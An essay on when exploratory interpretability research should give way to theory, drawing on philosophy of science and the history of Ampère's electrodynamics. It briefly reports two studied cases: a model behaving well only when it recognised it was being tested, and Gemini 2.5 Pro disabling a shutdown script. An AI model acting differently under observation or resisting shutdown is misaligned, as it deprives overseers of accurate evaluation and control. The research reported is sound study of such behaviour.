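# When Exploratory Interpretability Research Should Give Way to Theory

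## Exploratory, theory-driven and task-driven research on neural networks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody knows in advance how the resulting network will solve problems. Much of the field's work has been exploratory: researchers varied inputs and components, looked for regularities and coined terms for what they saw, without a theory to tell them which experiment to run next. In 2024 and 2025, part of the field began to choose and judge its projects by downstream tasks, which people can state and score without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its own shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*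 and gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Whether this shift marks the proper end of an exploratory phase is disputed. Exploration may have found what it could, making application the natural next step. Or researchers may have stopped exploring before they had the concepts they needed, because results disappointed them or because people outside the field wanted something useful for safety. Choosing between these accounts requires some idea of what a finished exploratory phase looks like.

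### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A network processes an input in steps, and at each step it computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. In a large language model, the list for a single word at a single layer has thousands of entries. It helps to picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, because most of the tools below work with directions in that space.

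A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the sentence mentioning a bridge. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition, which causes problems later.

The obvious place to look for features is in a network's neurons, the single entries of an activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, traces this idea to neuroscience, where the "neuron doctrine" treats the single nerve cell as the unit of function. It also reports that the idea ran into difficulty because single neurons often seem to respond to several different kinds of feature, which makes a neuron's role hard to describe coherently.

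*Superposition*, the leading hypothesis about why, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose activations have only two entries, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If the input has only feature 1, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We can estimate each feature's strength by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. This gives 2 for feature 1 and −1 for each of the other two. Setting negative results to zero then gives the right answer, even though three features share two dimensions. But if features 1 and 2 both occur at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the estimate for each is 0.5, half its true strength. Packing features this way causes little error when few of them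 occur together, but more when many do.

If networks do pack features like this, somebody has to unpack them. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the main tool for the job, and the main example of a sparse dictionary method. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f:

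f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to get x back:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and c is another list of offsets. An entry of the dictionary, with its strength in f, is a *latent*. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

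L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared term measures how badly the SAE reconstructed the activation. The other term is a sparsity penalty, equal to the total strength of the latents multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix the dictionary directions at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions in D. Some later designs limit the number of active latents directly instead of penalizing their strength.

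In the two-entry example, set all offsets to zero, use the three directions above in both encoder and decoder, and take λ = 0.2. For the activation (2, 0.2), the encoder computes 2, −0.83 and −1.17, and ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4, so the loss is 0.44. The SAE could have rebuilt the activation exactly with latent 1 at a strength of about 2.12 and latent 2 at about 0.23, but the penalty alone would then be 0.47. Training therefore favours using one latent and leaving a small error. The missing piece, (0, 0.2), is the *reconstruction error*. It might be noise or a faint trace of something the network relies on. The loss doesn't distinguish the two, because it only rewards short and accurate descriptions of activations. For the same reason, a latent may or may not correspond to a feature that the network uses.

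With a *linear probe*, by contrast, the researcher already has a property in mind, collects labelled examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier on the network's activations. The classifier learns a direction w and an offset b such that w·x + b is positive when the activation x comes from an example with the property. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing is older than mechanistic interpretability (the part of the field that studies a network's internal mechanisms), whose researchers later adopted it. Because a probe finds a correlation, it can succeed using information that is present in the activation but that the network never uses.

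A *steering vector* v is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from an activation x to change the model's behavior. The activation becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activation on inputs without some property from the average on inputs with it. Because steering intervenes on the model, it gives more evidence about cause than a probe does, but an imprecise change may affect several features at once when many share the same activation space.

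Sharkey and colleagues divide the field the same way. In reverse engineering, researchers first split the network into parts, for example with SAEs, then describe what each part does, and then test the description. In concept-based work, researchers start with a human concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, as they do with probes. Sharkey and colleagues argue for reverse engineering because networks may use concepts that no person would think to probe for. For example, a small network learned to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, by using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

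### Three reasons to run an experiment

None of these tools belongs to one kind of research. What separates the kinds is why somebody chose the experiment.

In *exploratory research*, researchers vary conditions systematically to find regularities and form concepts, without relying on a theory of the object to decide which experiments to run. In *theory-driven research*, they choose and design experiments to test or measure a claim from such a theory. In *task-driven research*, they choose and judge work by whether it solves a practical problem, with or without a theory.

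Three people could train a probe for French with identical code but for different reasons. A researcher might train it as one of two hundred probes, at every layer, to see which properties show up where. Another might train it to test a theory that language identity settles in the early layers. An engineer might train it to send French messages to a French-speaking support desk.

The idea of exploratory experiments comes from the history and philosophy of science, where three scholars independently introduced the term in the 1990s. Friedrich Steinle gave the most influential account in *Entering New Fields* (1997). He described experimentation that is not driven by specific theories, which researchers typically practise when they have no theory or, more fundamentally, no conceptual framework. He was arguing against a standard view that experiments exist to test theories. His best-known cases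 are Ampère's and Faraday's work on electricity and magnetism.

Exploration in this sense is disciplined and has its own guidelines. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, quote several of them: varying many experimental parameters, looking for stable empirical rules, and finding representations for stating those rules. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, adds another from Steinle's later work, which is to reduce the set-up to the conditions indispensable for the effect, so that the rule is easy to see.

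The demanding part of exploratory research is forming new concepts, which researchers may need when their existing ones don't describe a regularity cleanly. Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and chess notation. Researchers can keep listing exceptions, or they can describe directions in activation space instead of neurons. Interpretability researchers largely did the latter, which looks like the kind of conceptual revision Steinle has in mind. The fit isn't perfect, since Sharkey and colleagues point out that a theoretical paper had suggested as early as 1981 that representations need not line up with single neurons. Exploratory work later provided evidence for that suggestion.

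### How much theory can an exploratory experiment contain?

Steinle's cases come from a time when one person at a bench could vary the parts of an apparatus one by one, with very little theory in the background. Later philosophers asked whether the notion of exploratory experimentation still applies in sciences with big instruments and plenty of theory. Most concluded that it does, with some changes.

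*Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) compares two studies of how yeast cells regulate their genes as they divide. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford's group wanted to know whether a cell controls its supply of histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, by varying the amount of histone messenger RNA. They took samples every few minutes and measured that one RNA with a Northern blot, which yields one measurement at a time. In 1998, Paul Spellman's group, with no particular gene in mind, used DNA microarrays, glass slides that measure nearly all the messenger RNA in a cell at once. From about 400,000 measurements, they found some 800 genes whose activity rises and falls over the cell cycle, compared with about 100 found in two decades of work with narrower instruments.

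Franklin explains this in terms of efficiency. With a narrow instrument, an unguided guess will mostly find nothing, so a scientist needs a theory to choose what to measure. With a wide instrument, almost any intervention will change something in the readout, so exploring becomes efficient. She also distinguishes the theoretical background from local theory. Spellman's group had plenty of theoretical background in general molecular biology but no local theory, meaning a hypothesis about how particular genes behave. She defines exploration as work without a local theory.

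An SAE looks like a wide instrument, since one training run can return many thousands of latents, while a probe looks like a narrow one. That would explain why exploration became so attractive once SAEs worked on large models. But nobody knows beforehand what a latent measures, whereas each spot on a microarray holds copies of a known stretch of DNA, so biologists knew what it measured before they looked at it. Franklin thinks background theory is crucial to wide exploration because it tells researchers which kinds of thing could matter at all, and interpretability is weakest in this kind of theory. She also expects that, as the mapping of a system advances, further progress may eventually need theory-directed experiments even with wide instruments, but she doesn't say how anyone would recognise when that time has come.

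The philosopher Kenneth Waters drew a slightly different distinction, between theory-informed and theory-driven work. Researchers use theory to set up a theory-informed experiment or interpret its results, whereas theory is the reason for doing a theory-driven one. His main case, which Elliott discusses at length, is classical genetics between the 1920s and the 1940s. Geneticists had a good theory of inheritance and spent little effort testing it. They used it to find the gene variant behind a mutant, locate it on a chromosome, and learn something about whatever biological process the mutation had disturbed. Waters also separates experiments from research programmes. A programme can be exploratory overall and still contain many theory-driven experiments, so an increase in hypothesis tests would not show that a field's exploratory phase was over.

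Elliott studied research on the toxicity of nanoparticles and concluded that the single label "exploratory" covers too much. He proposed three dimensions: the aim of the research, the role of theory in it, and the method of varying parameters. Aims include finding regularities and forming concepts, as in Steinle, but also isolating particular entities, developing techniques and resolving anomalies. Theory may play almost no role, provide background, or serve as a foil. For instance, toxicologists had long measured dose by mass, and they explored nanoparticles partly because that rule seemed to fail there and surface area seemed to matter more. A single investigator may vary the parameters, as may a high-throughput instrument, a simulation, or a community whose members each try something different.

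The useful dimension of Elliott's scheme for interpretability is the aim of the exploration. It separates developing a technique from exploring what networks represent, and a field could finish one having barely begun the other. Much SAE research in 2024 went into new designs that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity, which can count as exploration aimed at developing a technique.

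Elliott's scheme is broad, and he worried that it might count nearly all experiments as exploratory. He responded with clear examples of experiments that are not, because the researchers sought a definite answer to a question they had set in advance. Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations were meant to settle whether starlight near the sun shifts as Einstein's theory or Newton's predicts. Meselson and Stahl set out to decide between specific hypotheses about how DNA copies itself.

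Colaço (2018), in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, disputed Franklin's claim that exploration lacks a local theory. He drew on studies of transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which researchers use magnetic pulses to excite or inhibit a region of the brain. One group tested a prediction that slow pulses on the right frontal lobe would relieve depression. Another group applied deep stimulation to the prefrontal cortex of depressed patients under four different protocols, with no hypothesis about which would work, to find out what might matter for treatment. Both groups relied on theories about how particular brain regions are linked to mood, but only the first tested a prediction. Colaço argues that whether an experiment is exploratory depends on how researchers use a theory, not on whether they have one.

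This is probably the most consequential correction for interpretability, because it fits SAEs so well. Superposition is a local theory in Franklin's sense because it is a claim about the object under study. Researchers who train an SAE to see what a model represents rely on superposition to justify looking for more directions than dimensions, but they do so without testing it. So the field has had a local theory for years and has kept exploring. This also makes a disappointing SAE hard to interpret, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the method may be a poor way of applying a correct hypothesis.

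In psychology, "exploratory" has taken on a different meaning. After many published findings failed to replicate, reformers asked researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Registered analyses then counted as confirmatory, and any others counted as exploratory. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, object that this defines exploration only as whatever is not confirmatory. Someone could then run invalid statistics and report the striking results, as long as they labelled the work honestly. Feest and Devezer compare real exploration to an Arctic expedition, which needs a plan and equipment. They characterize it by systematic variation of experimental or model parameters and by conceptual openness, meaning that researchers do not yet know how far their existing concepts apply. They add that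 data from an old hypothesis test carry the limits of that test, so exploring such data may never reveal what matters.

Some familiar interpretability work would not meet that standard. Looking through thousands of latents and publishing the dozen most appealing involves no preregistration or hypothesis, but it is exploration only if researchers also vary the conditions and report the uninteresting latents and the failures. If exploration has standards, a field can also explore badly, and disappointing results may be due more to how people explored than to what was there to find.

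Beauchemin and Staley report a criticism by the philosopher Jutta Schickore, who grants that historians have learned to recognise exploratory practice but finds no clear account in this literature of what it contributes to knowledge that theory testing does not. They reply that an experiment is exploratory because of the aims of the inquiry and the choices that follow from them, not because of any intrinsic property. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists use the same machine for searches that accept different risks of error. Some searches target the signature of one proposed new particle, while others give up some sensitivity to such a signature for a better chance of noticing something no model predicted.

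### Sorting three projects

A workable test is therefore to ask which decisions the researchers left open and what they would have counted as a reason to stop. Three projects in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrate this test.

In a project on entity recognition, the DeepMind team used SAEs to study language models and found representations of whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing. The team calls the project exploratory, which fits Steinle's account because the team did not derive the finding from a theory and then test it. The team now values the work more as evidence that SAEs are good for discovery than for its insights into hallucination, the tendency of models to make facts up. In Elliott's terms, the project's most important aim turned out to be developing a technique.

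A second project set out to test a prediction. The team reasoned that an interpretable classifier should be more robust, so a probe built from a few SAE latents should generalize better than an ordinary probe to data unlike its training data. The prediction mostly failed. This is a modest form of theory-driven research. The "theory" was only a sentence or two of plausible reasoning, far less developed than the one Eddington tested, but it was enough for the researchers to decide what to measure and what result would count against them.

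The project that fits two categories comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour gave a rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The work is task-driven because the problem was practical and came with a score, and the DeepMind post uses the same problem to illustrate a focused project. The work is also exploratory. The post returns to the case when it describes how Lindsey's team works. They try probes, steering and features in turn, following their curiosity until they see what is going on, and use an objective task mainly as a check at the end. Both labels are correct because the team took its problem from a practical task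 but chose most of the steps by exploring.

### Why a turn to tasks is not yet a turn to theory

Philosophers of science usually contrast exploration with theory, but a field can leave exploration for task-driven work instead. The DeepMind team's study of shutdown resistance is a clear example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers wanted to know whether this was misalignment or something harmless. They read the model's written reasoning, guessed that the behavior came from confusion about which instruction took priority, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first. The model then complied every time. The researchers answered their question without examining any activations, and they neither used nor produced a theory of neural networks.

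The term "proxy task" can obscure whether research is theory-driven or task-driven. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), the head of the DeepMind team, argues for grounding research in *proxy tasks*, which researchers can score today and which stand in for a larger goal they cannot yet study directly, such as catching deception in future models. But when the aim is to understand something, the team's written account allows the proxy task to be a falsifiable prediction that follows from the researchers' hypothesis. Under the definitions above, a project designed around such a prediction is theory-driven. A laboratory that says it now uses proxy tasks may therefore have begun to test theories about networks, or it may have stopped caring about them.

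Readers of the post disagreed over the same ambiguity. One commenter welcomed the turn, quoting Thomas Kuhn, the historian who popularized the word "paradigm", and took success on problems that practitioners regard as acute as proof that a field has become paradigmatic. On that view, the turn looks like a sign that the field is maturing. Another commenter thought that reasoning from expected impact steers people away from important science, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to forecast the uses of their theories before developing them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, argues that interpretability methods add overhead and have to compete with baselines (the simpler methods that a new method must beat) that don't. The methods that survive are then the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they produced any understanding.

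The complaint is strong against using task scores as the only measure, but weaker against using tasks at all, because the field already defines understanding partly in practical terms. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, success at a task shows understanding only if it comes from knowledge of the mechanisms. A probe that catches harmful requests meets this standard if it works because somebody identified the mechanism correctly. If somebody instead tried forty layers and kept the best one, a probe with the same score shows only that the information is somewhere in the network.

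Tasks can also push a field towards theory without anyone intending it. The DeepMind team writes that it learned far more about SAEs from proxy tasks than from months of improving reconstruction. When a method fails on a clear task, researchers have reason to ask which assumption was wrong, though whether they pursue the answer depends on their priorities.

### What a criterion has to do

A criterion for when to stop exploring must be usable while the exploration is still going on. Judging in hindsight is too easy, because once a science has a theory, textbook writers retell the earlier work in the theory's terms, and experiments that were guesswork at the time look like steps toward it. Someone deciding in 2024 whether to train another SAE had no such theory.

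A criterion has to be checkable at the time, but people also have to agree in advance on what result would count as failure. During its SAE work, the DeepMind team could check the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and this number kept improving. Yet six months after the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had set off much of the interest in SAEs, the team still felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. The team could not say how small the error would have to be, or what a somewhat smaller error meant.

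Steinle's *Challenging Established Concepts* (2002) opens with a passage that gives one hint about what to look for. According to the passage, experiments in a new field are poorly defined, but after the field has been studied thoroughly, the possible conclusions narrow to whether something exists and perhaps how much of it there is. An outsider could check for this narrowing without waiting for hindsight, by asking researchers to list the possible outcomes of their next experiment and what each would mean. Steinle himself considered specific expectations about outcomes a mark of theory-driven experiments.

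Three candidates make this hint more definite. The first is stable concepts, where separate groups apply a term such as "feature" to new cases in the same way. The second is quantitative laws, where a formula that researchers fitted to some networks also holds for networks they had not yet examined. The third is successful prediction, which requires writing the claim down before the experiment. Even a failed prediction can be informative. The claim about SAE probes turned out mostly wrong, but the team could state it beforehand and could tell that it had failed, and nobody had managed that with the reconstruction error.

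## How exploration gave way to theory in electrodynamics

All three candidates have a precedent in the early history of electrodynamics, the study of the forces that electric currents exert on each other and on magnets. At the start of 1820, no physicist had shown that such forces existed. By 1826, the French mathematician André-Marie Ampère had published a mathematical theory of them for steady currents. Between those dates, researchers explored, formed concepts, fitted laws and made predictions, so we can check the order in which they did so and whether any of these steps marked the end of exploration.

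### A force that neither attracted nor repelled

In July 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted, a professor in Copenhagen, announced that a wire connected to a battery turns a nearby compass needle. People had looked for such an effect in the twenty years since Alessandro Volta's battery first gave them a continuous current, and some had declared it impossible. Ørsted had a four-page report in Latin printed at his own expense and sent it to scientists across Europe, who easily repeated the experiment.

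Physicists found the movement of Ørsted's compass needle near a current-carrying wire hard to describe because it didn't fit the form of the existing force laws. In Newton's law for masses and Coulomb's laws for charges and magnetic poles, the force is proportional to the product of two quantities divided by the square of the distance, and it acts along the straight line between the bodies. *Ampère's Force Between Current Elements* (Assis, 2026) describes the basic case, with a horizontal wire above the needle and the current flowing from south to north. The needle's north pole swings west, which is neither towards the wire nor away from it. If the wire is below the needle, the north pole swings east. *How Scientists reach Agreement about new Observations* (Gooding, 1986) identifies two anomalies: the force seemed to act around the wire, and it changed from a push to a pull depending on where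 the needle was.

Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, the introduction to his book on the episode, shows how this affected scientific writing. The equipment was a battery, a wire and a needle, yet authors often needed half a page to describe its arrangement, using compass points and the position of the experimenter. Even then, they had described only one experiment and couldn't state a general rule. Ørsted had varied the materials, the wire's length and thickness, the battery's strength and the positions of the parts. He avoided the word "current" as too theoretical and wrote of an "electric conflict" that spread in circles around the wire, but few people took up the idea.

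Steinle calls such a phase a *formative period*. The field's basic concepts have become so unreliable that researchers can't use them even to state their results, and much of the work goes into building replacements. Researchers can't test a hypothesis they have no language to state, so experiments have to serve another purpose for a while. The new concepts remain provisional during this period. Afterwards, researchers stop revising them and use them to ask further questions. This shift is the original version of the first criterion, stable concepts.

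### Ampère's three weeks

Ampère was an unlikely person to build the replacements. He was 45 and, as Hofmann notes in *Ampère's Invention of Equilibrium Apparatus* (1987), had never done systematic research in physics. He attended the 4 September 1820 session of the Paris Academy of Sciences, where, according to the engineers' association IEEE, François Arago brought up Ørsted's discovery. Within about three weeks, Ampère had the concepts he would use for the rest of his work on the subject.

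Steinle reconstructed those weeks from working notes that earlier historians had not known. Ampère first looked for a general rule for how the wire moves the needle, and he found one within days. If a person swims along the wire in the direction of the current, facing the needle, the needle's north pole always moves to the swimmer's left. In the case above, the wire runs over the needle and the current flows north, so the swimmer is face down with their head to the north, and their left is west. If the wire runs under the needle, the swimmer lies on their back and their left is east. This rule covers both of Ørsted's cases and every other position of a wire alongside a needle.

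Ampère's swimmer rule works only if something in the wire has a direction, because otherwise we can't tell the swimmer's head from their feet. Blondel and Benseghir (2017) argue that Oersted's and Ampère's 1820 experiments led Ampère to the concept of electric current. Until then, researchers had interpreted Volta's battery using eighteenth-century concepts from the study of electricity produced by friction.

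The swimmer also led Ampère to a hypothesis. If currents turn compass needles, perhaps the Earth turns them because huge circular currents flow inside it, and perhaps every magnet contains circular currents too. Ampère spent a great deal of money testing this. He replaced one of two magnets with a spiral of wire carrying a current, and the spiral attracted or repelled the remaining magnet as a magnet would. When he replaced the second magnet as well, the two spirals attracted each other if their currents ran in the same direction and repelled each other if they ran in opposite directions. This was the first demonstration of a force between currents with no magnet present, and Ampère later named the new field "electrodynamics".

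At this point Ampère abruptly stopped exploring the wire and the needle, although he had left aside the arrangements in which the wire is perpendicular to the plane in which the needle turns. He now had a force that looked like ordinary attraction and repulsion, and Parisian physicists knew how to treat such forces mathematically. He stopped because this new problem appealed to him more and because Jean-Baptiste Biot was already competing with him.

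Ampère gave a different account at the time. *Ampère's Electrodynamics*, by Chaib and Assis, opens with a letter he wrote to his son that same month, in which he says he has done nothing but write a "grande théorie" of these phenomena and try experiments that the theory indicated, all of which succeeded. This counts against the idea of three purely exploratory weeks, and we can't dismiss it as hindsight. It fits the work on spirals, which Ampère did to test a hypothesis about magnets, but not the earlier search for the swimmer rule, which no theory prompted. The exploratory phase was probably real but shorter than three weeks, with theory-driven experiments beginning before it ended. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, accepts exploratory experiments as one cause of Ampère's speed, alongside his metaphysical views and his position outside the dominant school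 of French physics.

### Two laws by December

Biot belonged to that school and did not want new concepts. He and his assistant Félix Savart placed a small magnet near a long straight wire and timed its oscillations. The force is proportional to the square of the frequency, so if the magnet swings 71% as often at twice the distance, the force has fallen by half. Their battery weakened as they worked, and they needed elaborate routines to correct for it. They found that the force falls as 1/a, where a is the distance from the wire.

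Biot then worked out that each short piece of the wire would have to contribute a force proportional to sin ω / r², where r is the distance from the piece to the magnet's pole and ω is the angle between the piece and the line to the pole. Adding these contributions along an infinitely long wire gives 2/a, where a is the pole's perpendicular distance from the wire. This agrees with the measurements. Physicists still use the formula for each piece, now called the Biot–Savart law.

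The Biot–Savart law fits poorly with the expectation that laws follow stable concepts. Biot and Savart obtained it within months of Ørsted's announcement, by simplifying the arrangement until most of the puzzling spatial behaviour disappeared. Chaib and Assis list three errors in the derivation, but the law has lasted two centuries. In April 1821, Biot was still explaining Ampère's attractions between wires as the effect of wires becoming magnets, a view that physicists later abandoned.

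Ampère also wanted a law, and he meant to measure his way to it. By late September he had decided on its general form. He would divide each circuit into infinitely short pieces, or *current elements*, and look for a force that acts along the line between two elements and depends on their angles. In early October he wrote down a guess that he didn't publish, and then found that he couldn't measure how the force changes with the angles. He fell back on an assumption, that a short element pointing in any direction acts like a combination of elements along three perpendicular directions. With it, he needed to know the force only for a few simple arrangements, and he could find out about those without precise measurement. On 4 December 1820 he published a formula:

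F = (i i′ ds ds′ / r²)(sin α sin β cos γ + k cos α cos β)

Here i and i′ are the strengths of the two currents, ds and ds′ are the lengths of the elements, and r is the distance between them. The elements make angles α and β with the line joining them, and γ is the angle between the plane containing that line and the first element and the plane containing that line and the second. A positive F means attraction. The constant k determines the force between elements that both point along the joining line, and Ampère expected it to be zero.

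That month he also designed the first of his equilibrium experiments, which eventually replaced measurement in his work. In the apparatus Hofmann describes, a rectangular loop of wire hangs so that it can turn about a vertical axis. One of its vertical sides is halfway between two fixed vertical wires, one straight and the other bent into many small twists. Both wires repel that side, in opposite directions. If the loop stays still, the twisted wire pushes as hard as the straight one, so the sideways parts of the twists must cancel. This supports the assumption about combining elements. Ampère recorded no numbers, only that nothing moved. The arrangement also avoids the trouble Biot had with his battery, because a weaker current through both fixed wires weakens both pushes equally.

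Ampère didn't plan this method from the beginning. According to Hofmann, the apparatus was his response to an experimental anomaly that had delayed his plan to test the force law. He didn't prefer such experiments to other arguments at first, and four of them became the stated foundation of the theory only in the 1826 treatise.

### Faraday's rotations and Ampère's missing constant

In the summer of 1821, the editor of a London journal asked Michael Faraday to survey the new field. Faraday, a laboratory assistant at the Royal Institution, was trained in chemistry and knew almost no mathematics. He read everything, repeated the experiments and tried many ways of drawing the results. Humphry Davy, the institution's leading chemist, had already sprinkled iron filings on a card with a vertical wire through it and seen them form circles. He had also arranged the positions of a needle around the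 wire in the same pattern. Gooding describes simple objects that helped people see and remember what to look for, such as a cardboard disc marked with the direction of the magnetic effect. Faraday is said to have carried a cork with a pin stuck in it for the same purpose.

On 3 September 1821 Faraday was trying to reconcile two interpretations of his results. In one, a wire attracts or repels a magnetic pole depending on their positions. In the other, the effect runs in circles. He condensed his results into two diagrams and wrote beside them that the wire should move in circles around each pole, and the poles in circles around the wire. He had not yet seen either motion. His first apparatus didn't produce continuous rotation, but he kept changing it, and by the end of the day the wire was going round.

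This successful prediction was written down before the experiment, in the middle of an exploratory phase, and Faraday carried on exploring afterwards. He came to regard rotation as the basic effect and showed how to derive the attractions and repulsions from it. Ampère instead accepted the rotations as facts and derived them from forces along straight lines. Gooding writes that by the end of 1821 both interpretations had become definitive for the people who used them.

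Faraday's discovery then helped to complete Ampère's formula. Chaib and Assis begin their account of the final version with Faraday's rotations, which Ampère repeated and extended, producing rotation first with the Earth's magnetism alone and then with nothing but wires. In the course of this work he predicted that another arrangement would also rotate continuously, and it stayed still. The failure was informative because Ampère had a formula with an unknown number in it. If we leave the power of the distance open as well, and write rⁿ in place of r², a closed circuit can exert no force along the length of another element only if

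k = (1 − n)/2

With n = 2, this makes k equal to −1/2. Ampère had expected k to be zero, and he now had to accept a force he hadn't believed in.

### An exact law that left the theory open

In 1822 Ampère published the final formula. There is a neater way to write it, using the angle ε between the directions of the two elements, because cos ε equals sin α sin β cos γ + cos α cos β. Assis, in the lecture slides *Ampère's Electrodynamics* (2020), sets this version beside Newton's and Coulomb's laws:

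F = (i i′ ds ds′ / r²)(cos ε − (3/2) cos α cos β)

When two elements lie side by side with currents in the same direction, they are parallel, so ε is 0° and cos ε is 1. Each is at right angles to the line between them, so α and β are 90° and their cosines are 0. The bracket is 1, and the elements attract. When one element is behind the other on the same line, again with currents in the same direction, all three angles are 0°. The bracket is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and the elements repel each other half as strongly as the first pair attracted. Between these two arrangements, at α = β = 35.3°, the bracket is 0 and parallel elements exert no force on each other.

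The repulsion surprised Ampère, so he devised a test. He floated a bridge of wire on two troughs of mercury, so that current flowed along the mercury and then along the bridge in the same line. When he switched the current on, the bridge moved away, as he had predicted.

In 1845 Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher who apparently never did an experiment on electromagnetism, proposed a different formula. Assis writes both in modern vector notation. Let **ds** and **ds′** be arrows along the two elements, let **r̂** be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the second element to the first, and let K stand for μ₀ i i′/4π, where μ₀ is a constant of nature. The force on the first element is then

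Ampère: **F** = −(K/r²) **r̂** [2(**ds**·**ds′**) − 3(**r̂**·**ds**)(**r̂**·**ds′**)]

Grassmann: **F** = −(K/r²) [(**ds**·**ds′**) **r̂** − (**r̂**·**ds**) **ds′**]

For single elements, the two give different forces almost everywhere. The table gives forces in units of K ds ds′/r², in which Ampère's attraction between side-by-side elements is 2.

| Arrangement | Ampère | Grassmann |
|---|---|---|
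| Side by side, currents in the same direction | Attraction of 2 | Attraction of 1 |
| One behind the other, currents in the same direction | Repulsion of 1 | No force |
| First element along the joining line, second at right angles to it | No force | Sideways force of 1 on the first element, none on the second |

In the last row, Grassmann's formula breaks Newton's third law, which requires the two elements to exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

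Yet for closed circuits the formulas agree exactly. Subtract Grassmann's force from Ampère's and move along the second circuit one element at a time. At each step, the difference equals K times the change in the quantity

**Q** = **r̂** (**r̂**·**ds**)/r

**Q** depends only on our position on the second circuit relative to the first element. After a full trip around a closed circuit, **Q** returns to its original value, so its changes add up to zero. Chaib, in *Deduzindo d~F = id~l×~B da eletrodinâmica de Ampère*, makes the same connection in the opposite direction, deriving the modern formula for the force on a wire in a magnetic field from Ampère's law, for a closed circuit of any shape.

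Steady currents flow only in closed circuits, so none of Ampère's experiments could have distinguished the two laws. Even the floating bridge was part of a closed circuit, and the whole circuit pushes it with the same force under either law. James Clerk Maxwell later compared both laws with two more of his own. No measurement had decided between them, so he chose on principle, judging Ampère's the best because it alone made the forces between two elements equal, opposite and directed along the line joining them.

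Maxwell called Ampère's law for the force between current elements the "cardinal formula" of electrodynamics, but textbooks dropped it more than a century ago. Assis, who wants it restored, thinks this happened mainly because modern theory uses the Lorentz force law, which yields Grassmann's expression but not Ampère's. Lecture notes from NYU present Grassmann's expression as the "Biot-Savart Force Law", so students may learn it without seeing Grassmann's name or Ampère's alternative.

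### Duhem's objection

Ampère called his 1826 treatise a theory "uniquely deduced from experience". Caneva, in *Ampere, the Etherians, and the Oersted Connexion*, remarks that Ampère "made a great show" of following Newton's method, in which a scientist induces laws from phenomena and offers no hypothesis about causes. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem attacked Ampère's claim in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Experiments showed Ampère that certain wires stay still. To get a formula from this, he had to assume that a current consists of infinitely short elements, although nobody can cut a piece out of a current without stopping it. He also had to assume that the force between circuits is the sum of the forces between pairs of elements, that each of these forces acts along the line between the two elements, and that it falls with some power of the distance. Other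 physicists started from the same experiments with other assumptions and reached other formulas. Duhem also pointed out that Ampère admits near the end of the treatise that he hasn't had time to have some of the instruments built, so he had not performed one of the four experiments from which he said he had deduced the theory.

Grassmann's formula supports Duhem's view, because the same observations allow a different law if the force need not act along the line joining the current elements. But Duhem went further and held that experiment had done little more than awaken Ampère's intuition, which seems too strong. Ampère had intuitively taken k to be zero, and had to change it when a wire did not rotate. Experiments constrained him tightly once he had made his assumptions, but they could not determine whether he should make them.

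### What happened first

Steinle's 2002 paper opens with a passage about narrowing conclusions by Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist who wrote about how scientists come to agree. Applied to 1820, the passage suggests a sequence in which researchers explore, their concepts settle, laws appear and exploration ends. Ampère's work roughly follows this sequence. He had the swimmer rule and the concept of current in September, a provisional formula in December and the final one in 1822. But Biot found a law without any new concepts, and Faraday, who had new concepts and a striking prediction in 1821, produced no mathematical law in the rest of his career.

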